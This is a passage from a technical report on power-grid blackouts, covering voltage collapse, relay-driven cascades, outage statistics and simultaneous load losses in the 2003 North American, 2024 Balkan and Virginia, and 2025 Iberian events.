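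Albania's voltage collapsed too, although none of its transformers had automatic voltage regulation and its operators moved no tap changers by hand. Tap changers in Albania therefore did not increase demand there. Those in other countries could still have contributed to its collapse, because Albania was connected to Montenegro when the decline began, and demand restored in one country can lower the voltage in another. The records can't show how much of the decline tap changers caused, because generators were disconnecting during the same two minutes.

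### Relays that followed their settings

ENTSO-E analysed 21 disconnections of lines and cables. Relays made 19 of them, and staff made the other two by hand. All 19 relays acted as they were set to. The grid operators supplied the data for this finding, and ENTSO-E did not audit it.

The overload relay on the line between Albania and Kosovo was set to disconnect it after 10 seconds above its limit, the one within Montenegro after 1.7 seconds, and the third after 20 seconds. An overload usually takes longer than these delays to damage a line, and operators cannot find and carry out a remedy in 1.7 seconds. Each relay protected its own line, but together they removed three of the paths that were still bringing power into the area. ENTSO-E lists these three disconnections as a root cause and asks its members to review their settings.

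Protection systems also disconnected generators. Larger plants producing about 770 MW in total disconnected before the final outages at 12:24:22, mostly because of low voltage or high current. A solar plant in Albania was among the first, at 12:21:52, and two units of the Tuzla power station in Bosnia and Herzegovina disconnected in the last minute before those outages. Customers' demand remained, so the lines had to bring in more power from further away.

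The cable to Italy had a more mixed effect. Its converters can't regulate reactive power and consume a lot of it, which probably explains why the voltage nearby rose briefly when the cable shut down. In Albania, the voltage mostly rose higher than it had been before the first overload relay acted. But a reactor at the converter station stayed connected until the end. Unlike a capacitor, a reactor absorbs reactive power, to keep the voltage from rising too high. This one had been absorbing about 72 megavars before the first fault. It absorbed less as the voltage fell, but it still made the shortage worse.

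The most obvious failure was not keeping vegetation away from two lines. Some equipment at the Kardia end of the second line was also out of service, including the function that briefly disconnects one of the three phases and then tries to reconnect it. That probably made no difference, because the same attempt failed at the Zemblak end. CGES's *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident* (2025), the account of Montenegro's grid operator, attributes the blackout to seven causes that happened to coincide. The coincidence was partly luck, but several of the causes, such as the relay settings and the control-room models, would have been in place on any other hot day.

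### Nine air conditioners

Air conditioners can make tap changers more dangerous than simpler loads do. Prompted by the 2024 blackout, Zanelli, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Tap Changers and Nonlinear Loads on Voltage Stability*, measured nine small plug-in air conditioners of a kind common in European homes. They lowered the voltage to each one from 245 volts (1.06 per unit) in 5-volt steps, holding each level for 40 seconds to let brief effects die away. They ended each test when the compressor stopped, at around 140 volts (0.6 per unit), although the air conditioner was still drawing current.

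They fitted one curve to the active power and another to the reactive power. With v for the voltage in per unit, and Pₙ and Qₙ for the active and reactive power at normal voltage, the curves are

P = Pₙ(2.175v² − 3.521v + 2.347)

Q = Qₙ(81.870v² − 143.147v + 62.270).

These give the following values:

| Voltage (per unit) | Active power (multiple of Pₙ) | Reactive power (multiple of Qₙ) |
|---|---|---|
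| 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 5.9 |

The active power of these air conditioners hardly changes as the voltage falls. At 0.6 per unit they draw slightly more than normal, while a plain heating element draws 36% of its normal power. The drop in voltage therefore does almost nothing to reduce their load on the grid, even before any tap changer moves. Their reactive power first drops, and around 0.9 per unit they supply a little reactive power because their motors contain capacitors. Below about 0.8 per unit, their reactive demand climbs steeply. One of the units drew 495 watts and 39 vars at normal voltage. On the fitted curve, a unit of that size would draw about 230 vars at 0.6 per unit, a voltage at which a capacitor bank supplies only 36% of its normal output.

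Zanelli and colleagues then put this load into a model with a constant voltage source, a 100-kilometre line and a transformer with a tap changer. The air conditioners changed the shape of the nose curve. The voltage fell faster at light load than with ordinary loads, then levelled off, then dropped very steeply near the tip. The tip was also at a higher voltage. A grid with this curve would give less warning, because its voltage changes little over the middle of the load range and drops late.

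In the model, each tap step towards restoring the customers' voltage also lowered the maximum power the grid could deliver, so the tap changer was raising demand while reducing the grid's ability to meet it. This did not happen with the ordinary loads. Their mix of active and reactive power is the same at every voltage, so a tap step moves the grid along a single nose curve, as in Van Cutsem's simulated grid. An air conditioner's mix depends on its own voltage, which the tap changer alters, so each step gives the grid a different curve with its own maximum. Below about 0.7 per unit, tapping made little difference to the curves.

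Finally, Zanelli and colleagues calculated whether each point on the curve was stable, meaning that a small disturbance would die out rather than grow under the tap changer's control. With an ordinary load that consumed some reactive power, every point above the tip was stable and every point below it was unstable, which is the textbook result. With air conditioners, both sides had stable and unstable points. Operators therefore can't assume that tap changers will hold the voltage steady just because the grid is on the upper part of its nose curve, which engineers usually consider safe.

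The model is very simple and leaves out much of what happened in June 2024. It has one line and one load, and only the tap changer changes over time. It omits generator regulators and the gradual recovery of demand through thermostats. The load consists entirely of air conditioners, whereas their real share was about a third. Nine portable units also may not represent the larger fixed systems in offices and hotels. Zanelli and colleagues conclude that tap changers and such loads together can cause or worsen a voltage collapse. Their results support this as a possibility but do not include an estimate of how much the combination contributed to the blackout.

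## The 2003 North American blackout and how outages spread

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The grid lost 61,800 MW of load, more than seventeen times the loss in South-East Europe in 2024. Some areas had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Like the 2024 blackout, it began on a summer afternoon with power lines touching trees. But the voltage in Ohio was low and steady, not collapsing, when relays began to disconnect one overloaded line after another.

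### An afternoon without alarms

FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, was short of reactive reserves that day. At 13:31 it lost a 597 MW generator at its Eastlake plant. The generator had been raising its rotor current to support a falling voltage, and its protection system shut it down. FirstEnergy then had to import more power over its remaining lines. According to simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the loss was a critical step. With the generator running, the grid could have lost its first major line that afternoon and still withstood any further single outage without exceeding emergency limits.

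Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The server that ran it failed at 14:41 and the backup failed at 14:54. The control system was still collecting measurements, so the operators could have searched the individual displays for trouble, but nothing alerted them that the alarms had failed, and they did not realise it for more than an hour. The company's computer staff were working on the servers, but the investigators found no sign that the staff had told the control room.

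The operators therefore discounted what other people told them. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a shared line that had disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it and did not follow up. At 15:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time and warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer."

A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check. Its software for estimating the state of the grid began having problems at about 12:15 because of an outdated entry for one power line. An analyst corrected the entry but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. The software was not fully working again until 16:04.

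Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its main 345 kV lines:

| Time | Line | Load when it disconnected (share of emergency rating) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree contact |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree contact |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree contact |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Relay action, with no short circuit |

The first three lines failed because the trees under them had grown too tall, though none of the lines was overloaded. A trimming crew was working three spans away when the second line touched a tree. After the first loss, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the single-outage rule to make the grid secure again. The second line failed after 26 minutes, before the operators knew about the first.

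The lost lines' power moved onto the lower-voltage 138 kV network. Starting at 15:39, sixteen of that network's lines failed, many after sagging into objects below. One carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before disconnecting at 16:05:55. The Sammis–Star line disconnected two seconds later.

Until then, operators could still have stopped the blackout by cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force estimated that cutting 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 16:05, the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 MW. FirstEnergy had no system to cut demand automatically when voltage was low, and its operators did not cut any manually.

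### Why heavy load can resemble a short circuit

The Sammis–Star line had a distance relay, the most common kind of protection on transmission lines. The relay divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. During a short circuit, the voltage at the fault is close to zero, so the voltage at the relay is the drop along the wire between them. Dividing that drop by the current gives the wire's impedance, which is proportional to its length, so a low impedance indicates a nearby fault.

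Such a relay usually has three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and acts immediately. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment further away fails to clear a fault. Because Zone 3 reaches so far, it responds to higher impedances, which are closer to those of ordinary load.

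When a line carries the same power at a lower voltage, its current rises and the impedance measured by the relay falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.8 per unit voltage, the measured impedance is 36% lower than normal. Loads that restore their consumption after a voltage drop keep the power flow up, which moves the measured impedance closer to the relay's limit.

The relay also takes account of the angle by which the current lags the voltage. The angle is large in a short circuit, because the line itself is mostly reactive, and smaller for ordinary load. In *Emergency Control Measures Against Long Term Voltage Instability*, Alexopoulou and Nikolaidis describe a common design whose trip zone is a circle on a graph of resistance and reactance. If Z is the measured impedance and ρ is the centre of the circle, the margin before the relay trips is

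M = |Z − ρ| − |ρ|.

The relay trips if M stays below zero for longer than the delay. Suppose the centre lies at a reactance of 0.4 per unit. The following values show how a healthy line can enter the zone:

| Voltage | Current | Angle of lag | Impedance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 20° | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 20° | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 40° | 0.42 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the line is heavily loaded at low voltage and the relay has almost no margin left. In the third, the voltage and current are the same, but more of the flow is reactive, and the relay trips. All these conditions were present on Sammis–Star, and its relay operated as designed. The current was above the line's emergency rating, the voltage at the Star substation was about 0.91 per unit, and the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.

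Overloads had set off backup relays before 2003. In November 1965, a backup relay disconnected one of five lines from an Ontario power station towards Toronto because the flow had exceeded the relay's 375 MW setting, which the operators did not know. The other four lines disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting blackout affected 30 million people.

The same relay behaviour can be part of a genuine voltage collapse. Alexopoulou and Nikolaidis simulated the Greek grid under steadily growing demand. Tap changers kept restoring the load, and several generators reached their limiters. After 909 seconds, a zone 3 relay disconnected a line that had no fault, and a 400 kV line then tripped. The voltage collapsed at 1,310 seconds.

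### From Ohio to New York in five minutes

When the Sammis–Star line disconnected, it cut the last 345 kV path from south-eastern to northern Ohio. Over the next four and a half minutes, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays with a similarly long reach, disconnected another thirteen important lines. At first, the grid settled after each loss. Then, at 16:09:06, a line in western Ohio disconnected with its voltage at about 0.8 per unit, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW.

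Lines across Michigan began disconnecting at 16:10:36. At 16:10:38.6, northern Ohio lost its last 345 kV connection to Pennsylvania along the south shore of Lake Erie. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit were still drawing power, and the only major route left to supply them ran around the other side of the lake, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan surged from 250 to 350 MW up to 3,700 MW, then reversed within about two seconds, sending 2,100 MW back into Ontario.

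Generators in different regions were now falling out of step. Engineers call this angle instability, after the angle between the positions of the generators' rotors. Large swings in power and voltage crossed the grid, and relays disconnected the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

The separated area had been importing power, so its frequency fell. Automatic schemes disconnected 10,648 MW of demand in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario, but the area kept breaking up into smaller islands, most of which lost power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Of these units, 6% disconnected before the surge around the lake, another 10% in the next seven seconds, and 84% after the north-east had separated. Some units had low-voltage relays set to trip at 90% of nominal voltage or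 higher. The Task Force doubted that turbines needed this protection and recommended a threshold no higher than 80%. Other units shut down because they had too little load left to serve, and one near Detroit disconnected on high voltage.

The disconnections that split the north-eastern grid also protected neighbouring areas. Once the lines to Pennsylvania and most of New Jersey had opened, the disturbance could not travel further south. Most of New England formed an island whose generation roughly matched its demand. Another island in western New York, with large hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence, continued to supply about 5,700 MW of demand. Québec was largely unaffected because its links to its neighbours used direct current.

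The Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and 3 relays did not cause the blackout but greatly widened and accelerated it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have stayed up for another 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into an obstacle, which could have given people time to shed load. That is plausible, but the extra time would have helped only if FirstEnergy's operators, or someone with authority over them, had used it, and the operators had already let an hour pass without acting.

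### Was it a voltage collapse?

The Task Force rejected the label "voltage collapse" for the blackout. Cleveland and Akron had just enough reactive power to meet their demand, with little in reserve. After each line failed, the voltage dropped to a lower level and stayed there until the next one failed. The first lines disconnected after touching trees, and later ones because of overload. Beyond Ohio, the cascade spread through power swings. Voltage instability was "a companion to, not a driver of" the angle instability that disconnected lines and generators.

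The steady voltages are good evidence for this conclusion. If demand had exceeded the maximum power the grid could deliver, tap changers and other controllers would have kept driving the voltage down between line failures. The evidence is weaker for the final minutes, because the Task Force's detailed simulation had reached only 16:10:40 when it published its report. The Task Force described its explanations of later events as its best hypotheses.

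Low voltage still mattered a great deal because it reduced the impedance that the relays measured and contributed to the loss of the Eastlake generator. The investigators also thought that automatic load shedding at low voltage might have prevented the cascade. A grid can therefore need protection against low voltage even when its voltage is not collapsing.

New England came closer to a collapse after the main event. Its voltage first rose too high, and relays disconnected capacitors. Then much of the industrial demand returned automatically and the voltage dropped again, which put parts of the region at risk. By 16:40, operators had disconnected about 500 MW in Connecticut and western Massachusetts to stabilise the island.

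### How many outages does each outage cause?

Researchers often model a cascade as a branching process, in which each outage causes some number of further outages. The average number, λ, determines how far the cascade spreads. If λ is 0.4, ten initial outages lead to an average of 4 more, which lead to 1.6, then 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17. With λ at 0.8 the total is 50, and at 0.95 it is 200. Once λ exceeds 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but it can also grow until no equipment is left to fail.

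Utilities record when lines disconnect, which is enough for a rough estimate of λ. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) estimated λ from nine years of data from a grid of about 200 lines and used it to predict how often cascades of each size would occur.

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) uses a larger data set of 10,942 automatic outages over 14 years at one North American utility. It groups the outages by the time between them. A gap of an hour or more starts a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation within the same cascade. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84% had only one generation and so did not spread.

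These counts put λ between 0.22 and 0.39. Every cascade has at least one initial outage, so at most 4,255 outages, or 39% of the total, came later. The cascades contained 2,426 later generations with at least one outage each, so at least 22% of all outages came later. On an average day, this grid was well below the level at which cascades sustain themselves.

The average combines a low rate at the first step with a much higher rate at later steps. Only 16% of first generations led to a second, but 55% of later generations (1,328 of 2,426) led to another. A branching process with the same λ at every step would therefore underestimate how often long cascades occur. One explanation is that each failure weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Another is that storms cause many outages within an hour, and sorting by time counts them as a cascade even if none caused another. *Revisiting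 and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, a 2023 study of long-term records from several grids, leaves separating cascades from random outages to future work with more structured data.

*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) estimated how much protection systems spread outages within moments of a fault. It used data from BPA, which runs much of the transmission network in the US Pacific Northwest, and from New York's grid operator. It fitted a distribution in which the probability of k lines disconnecting together is proportional to 1/kˢ, so a lower s means more spread. The estimated s was 4.09 for BPA and 4.17 for New York. With these values, about 93% of events involve only one line, and 0.5 to 0.6% involve four or more.

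Counting only line outages may also underestimate how much failures spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) counted line outages, lost load and isolated parts of the network together in simulated blackouts. The estimated spread was greater than for any one type alone, and closer to the critical value of 1.

### The record of blackout sizes

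Very large blackouts are rare, but much more common than they would be if failures were independent. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, reviewed records from several countries. In North America from 1984 to 1998, the frequency of blackouts fell roughly as a power of their size, with an exponent between −1.3 and −2.0 depending on the measure of size. Studies of Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China found exponents between −1.6 and −1.9.

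With an exponent of −2, blackouts above a given size are ten times as common as those above ten times that size. With −1.6, they are only four times as common. Standard calculations with independent failures imply an exponential distribution, under which blackouts above the average size would be about 8,000 times as common as those above ten times the average. If a blackout's cost is proportional to its size, the few largest blackouts in a power-law record can together cost as much as all the small ones, or more.

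The record is short, however, and has the least data on the largest blackouts. The power law must also stop holding at some size, because no blackout can be larger than the grid. Dobson and colleagues note that several other heavy-tailed distributions fit the North American data on multiple line failures reasonably well. The large events are also not all cascades. The Task Force printed a similar record for 1984 to 1997 and pointed out that widespread weather damage caused some of its outages.

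### A critical loading

A heavily loaded grid is more prone to cascades because its equipment has less spare capacity to take on load from failed components. The 2007 review describes CASCADE, a deliberately simple model that includes only this mechanism. Its many identical components start with random loads. A component fails when its load exceeds a limit, and each failure adds the same small amount of load to every other component.

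Suppose there are 10,000 components with a limit of 1, and their loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. Each failure adds 0.00005 to every load. Raising the minimum packs the components closer to the limit, so each failure pushes more of them over it:

| Average load | Further failures per failure (λ) | Average total per initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
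| 0.70 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.74 | 0.96 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | Limited only by the number of components |

Going from 0.50 to 0.60 makes little difference, while the last step from 0.74 to 0.75 removes the limit. This resembles the tip of the nose curve, where a small increase in demand also has a disproportionate effect, but the mechanism is different. In CASCADE, components fail and pass on their load. They do not act to restore their consumption, and total output does not peak and then fall.

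At the critical loading, the number of failures follows a power law with an exponent of about −1.5, within the range of the North American record. More realistic simulations also have critical points. Carreras, Dobson and colleagues (2002) found in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* that operating near these points can produce power-law tails like those in the blackout data. Such models, including one called OPA, calculate how power redistributes after a random line outage, adjust generation and demand to fit, disconnect some of the overloaded lines, and repeat until no more lines fail. Because OPA assumes the same voltage everywhere and leaves out reactive power, it can represent a cascade of overloads but not a voltage collapse.

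### Do grids drift towards the critical point?

Dobson, Carreras, Newman and their colleagues argue that grids end up near their critical loading, even though no engineer would choose to run one there. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, it has few blackouts, so its owners see little reason to pay for more, and growing demand uses up the margin. Once capacity runs short, large blackouts lead engineers to strengthen the grid. These two pressures balance near the critical point. Physicists call this self-organised criticality and usually illustrate it with a sandpile that stays close to its steepest stable slope as grains fall on it.

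Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, put these pressures into a model in which demand grows, engineers respond to failures, and generating capacity expands. In their 2007 review, Dobson and colleagues report that such a model moves to a critical point and produces a power law. They also conclude that an upgrade that reduces the number of blackouts at first may allow the loading to rise and eventually make large blackouts more frequent.

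The years before 2003 offer some support for the first half of the argument. The Task Force observed that North American utilities had built no major transmission projects for 10 to 15 years and had met rising demand by using existing lines more heavily. It thought the grid was operating closer to its limits than a few years earlier.

The power law is weaker evidence of a critical point than it may seem, because a series of storms of widely varying severity could also produce a power law. The model's drift is not independent evidence, since the modellers built in the pressures that cause it. The drift confirms that those pressures would be enough to cause it, but doesn't show that they govern real grids.

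The outage data also fit the argument imperfectly, because a λ of 0.22 to 0.39 is far from 1. Supporters could answer that a 14-year average includes many nights and mild days, and that the danger lies in a few stressed hours. The 55% continuation rate in later generations is compatible with that answer, but a proper test would require estimates of λ at different levels of loading.

Another objection is that loading was only one of the causes in 2003. The first line failed at 44% of its rating, and better tree trimming or a working alarm would have made a large difference without any new capacity. The balance between the two pressures also depends on the rules. The Task Force wanted reliability standards to be mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. If regulators enforce a margin even when there have been no recent blackouts, owners cannot use it up so freely. The drift is therefore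 best understood as a tendency that institutions can resist.

### Failures that jump

In simple models of contagion, a failure spreads from one point in a network to its immediate neighbours, as a disease spreads between people in contact. These models may describe how one AI agent copies a habit from another, but they describe power grids poorly. When a line disconnects, the line that takes on the most of its current, or has the least spare capacity for it, may be far away. In 2003, the loss of a line on the south shore of Lake Erie sent power through New York and Ontario.

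Such jumps are common in the 14-year data set. Dobson and colleagues measured the distance between successive generations of outages by counting the substations on the shortest path between them. In 23% of cases, the same line disconnected again. In 17%, the next outage was on a neighbouring line, and in the remaining 60% it was further away. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400. Some of the jumps may be separate effects of the same storm, but a model in which only neighbouring lines can fail next would still miss most of them.

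Contagion models can also get the direction of the effect wrong. In a simple epidemic, each new infection puts others at greater risk, but a line outage in a grid can reduce the load elsewhere, especially if it cuts off customers. The line that linked northern Ohio to Pennsylvania carried less after Hanna–Juniper failed, probably because customers had been cut off. Predicting where a cascade will go, or which disconnections will help to stop it, therefore requires the flows, the spare capacity on each line and the relay settings as well as a map of the grid's connections.

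## Equipment that disconnects to protect itself: Virginia in 2024 and Iberia in 2025

In the 2003 blackout, relays owned by grid companies spread the failure from line to line. Data centres and power plants also have equipment that disconnects them when the voltage is too far from normal, but their owners choose the settings to protect their own property. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected within a minute and a half, and the grid kept running. On 28 April 2025, wind and solar plants in Spain disconnected in quick succession, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The disconnections raised the voltage in both cases.

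### Six short circuits in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device called a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. The fullest account is the January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids.

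Many short circuits on overhead lines last only a moment, so utilities set circuit breakers to reconnect a line automatically after a short wait. This line's breakers made three attempts at each end. Because the fault was permanent, every attempt caused another short circuit, and the relays disconnected the line again. The first attempt happened at both ends together and the later ones separately, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds:

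| Time after first dip | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 0.5 s | Both ends reconnect | 66 ms |
| 15.9 s | End A, second attempt | 58 ms |
| 21.3 s | End B, second attempt | 50 ms |
| 76.2 s | End A, third attempt | 66 ms |
| 81.7 s | End B, third attempt | 59 ms |

The voltage nearby fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit during the dips and recovered each time the relays cleared the fault. All the utility's protection worked correctly. The data centres that disconnected did so through their own equipment, not the utility's.

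Computers can't tolerate even a short loss of supply, so data centres have backup systems that take over at once when the voltage dips. The most common kind uses batteries and returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Another kind uses a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff normally have to switch the load back manually.

Some data centres also had controls that counted voltage dips. Typically, three dips within one minute switched the site to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it manually. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025), a slide deck by a NERC engineer, calls this philosophy "3 strikes you're out". The rule is reasonable for a single owner, because batteries can carry the load only briefly and a grid that has dipped three times in a minute may well dip again.

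The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. It disconnected about 1,260 MW of load, 84% of the total loss, which did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the lost load to the interaction between the line's reconnection schedule and the counting rule.

With 1,500 MW less demand, generators were producing more than customers used, so the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz before settling about four minutes later. The voltage reached 1.07 per unit because the lines consumed less reactive power while the capacitors kept supplying it. Operators disconnected some capacitors to lower the voltage. Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC pointed out that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not for the loss of so much load.

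### Why the data centres acted together

*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centres disconnected from the grid that evening, with an average load of roughly 21 MW each. Losing only one would hardly have affected the grid. The data centres disconnected without exchanging messages because the same voltage dips reached all of them and many had the same rule for responding.

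In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, a data-centre power engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that the similarity arose because the industry copied reference designs from campus to campus. Designers chose cautious settings when the sector was too small to matter to the grid. For each site, moving to batteries costs almost nothing, while an interruption to the computers is expensive. Even on the day of a large loss of load, a data centre's own records show a success, because its computers kept running.

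Engineers usually give a grid's relays different delays, so that the one nearest a fault acts first. Savalia notes that nobody had coordinated the data centres in this way, either with one another or with the utility's reconnection schedule. The same weakness could arise wherever many copies of one design receive the same signal, including among AI agents that run on the same model.

The 2024 event was therefore mostly a case of many sites responding the same way at once. It was not a cascade, because one site's disconnection did not cause the next. So more spare capacity on the grid would not have kept these sites connected, but a longer count or more time between reconnection attempts might have.

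### A larger loss in 2026

PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in the same area on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it recorded the largest such loss in its history, about 3,800 MW, or 3.8% of its total load at the time.

This time a conductor had pulled loose on a 230 kV line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the timeline that PJM and the local utility, Dominion, presented in August. The line opened at 07:56:09 and immediately made one failed attempt to reconnect. Further attempts followed after 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds, almost exactly the same schedule as two years earlier.

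The first loss, 2,970 MW, appears in the timeline 24 seconds after the line opened, by which time the area had been through four short circuits. That would fit the counting rule, although the preliminary findings do not mention it. A second loss of 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds after the first. (The two add up to slightly more than the net drop in PJM's load.)

PJM attributes the second loss of load to the high voltage that the first had caused. If so, the event became a small cascade, in which data centres that disconnected because of low voltage raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. But the line's last reconnection attempt came only ten seconds before the second loss, and Dominion concluded that load disconnected during the reconnection attempts. The last short circuits may therefore have caused some of the second loss.

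The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and one nearby generator absorbed 266 megavars to hold the voltage down. Some capacitors disconnected automatically, and two reactors were in service within four minutes. The data centres' owners reconnected their load within half an hour.

In January 2026, NERC (2026) published a second incident review, about similar losses of load at cryptocurrency-mining sites that cut their consumption when the voltage dips. In May it issued an "Essential Actions" alert on computing loads, with responses due by 3 August. Savalia reports that NERC used the alert to ask grid planners to collect each site's backup settings, its reconnection timing and the rates at which its load can rise and fall.

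On 16 July 2026, six days before the record loss, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December. The first phase covers requirements for connecting to the grid and data for computer models. It does not require data centres to stay connected through a dip, and PJM expects that requirement only in 2027. The drafts have also varied in whom they cover, with Savalia citing a threshold of 20 MW and Wharton 50 MW. The Texas grid operator acted sooner, and its rules on staying connected through disturbances took effect on 1 August 2026.

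### Spain before the blackout

In Spain, it was generators that disconnected. At noon on 28 April 2025, a mild and sunny Monday, the south-west of the country was sending large amounts of solar and wind power to other regions. Spain was exporting about 5 GW. The voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30 but was within its permitted range.

The expert panel that investigated the blackout had 49 members from European grid operators, coordination centres and regulators. It published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out the main findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a longer summary.

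Two oscillations preceded the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08, the power electronics of a generating plant or similar installation made power and voltage swing 0.63 times a second, mostly within Iberia. From 12:19 to 12:22, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds. The Spanish and French operators damped both oscillations by connecting more lines, reducing exports to France, and setting the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power.

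These measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. Additional lines help to damp oscillations by tying the grid together more firmly, but they also supply reactive power when lightly loaded. Reduced exports lowered the current on other lines, so those lines consumed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected reactors when the voltage dropped at times during the oscillations. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. But the grid now had a surplus of reactive power and fewer reactors to absorb it.

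### Weak control of a rising voltage

Spain's large wind and solar plants did not regulate voltage. The rules required them to hold a fixed power factor, which means keeping reactive power in constant proportion to active power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give an example with a power factor of 0.98, at which

Q = 0.203P.

A plant producing 500 megawatts on these terms absorbs about 100 megavars. If its output falls to zero, so does its absorption, even if the voltage is already too high. Such plants can also change their output quickly, for instance when market schedules change, and the panel found that some of these changes altered the voltage about as fast as switching equipment on or off.

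Conventional plants had to regulate voltage, but the panel found their support ineffective. They had to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large plants fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond and set no penalty for falling short.

Staff controlled Spain's shunt reactors manually, and about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Once the voltage began to climb, they had no time to decide to connect the rest or to carry out the switching.

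Small solar installations made the rise in voltage worse, though no one could see this at the time. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current to alternating current, showed that rooftop systems were disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. Homes that had been supplying themselves then drew from the grid, so local networks took more power from the transmission network. In parts of the grid this reduced the flow on the transmission lines, which raised the voltage further.

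Spain's voltage limits also left little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. For some plants, the highest permitted network voltage was therefore also the limit above which they could disconnect.

### From a voltage rise to a blackout

The main events in the final minute and a half were these:

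| Time | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants with a fixed power factor reduce output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several renewable plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
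| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

The often-quoted loss of 2.5 GW of generation appears to be the sum of the last three power figures and the 208 and 317 MW before them. The total is approximate because some of the 317 MW may have been a real increase in demand. It may also be too low. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, notes that the change in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW in the third group of disconnections, but the panel could identify only 928 MW.

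The Granada transformer was absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power when it tripped. The entire 500 MW reduction in output would have removed less absorption than that at a power factor of 0.98. The voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within normal limits, but the relay that disconnected it measured the 220 kV side, where the voltage was high enough to trip it. Operators monitoring the main transmission voltages could have seen an acceptable value when the cascade began.

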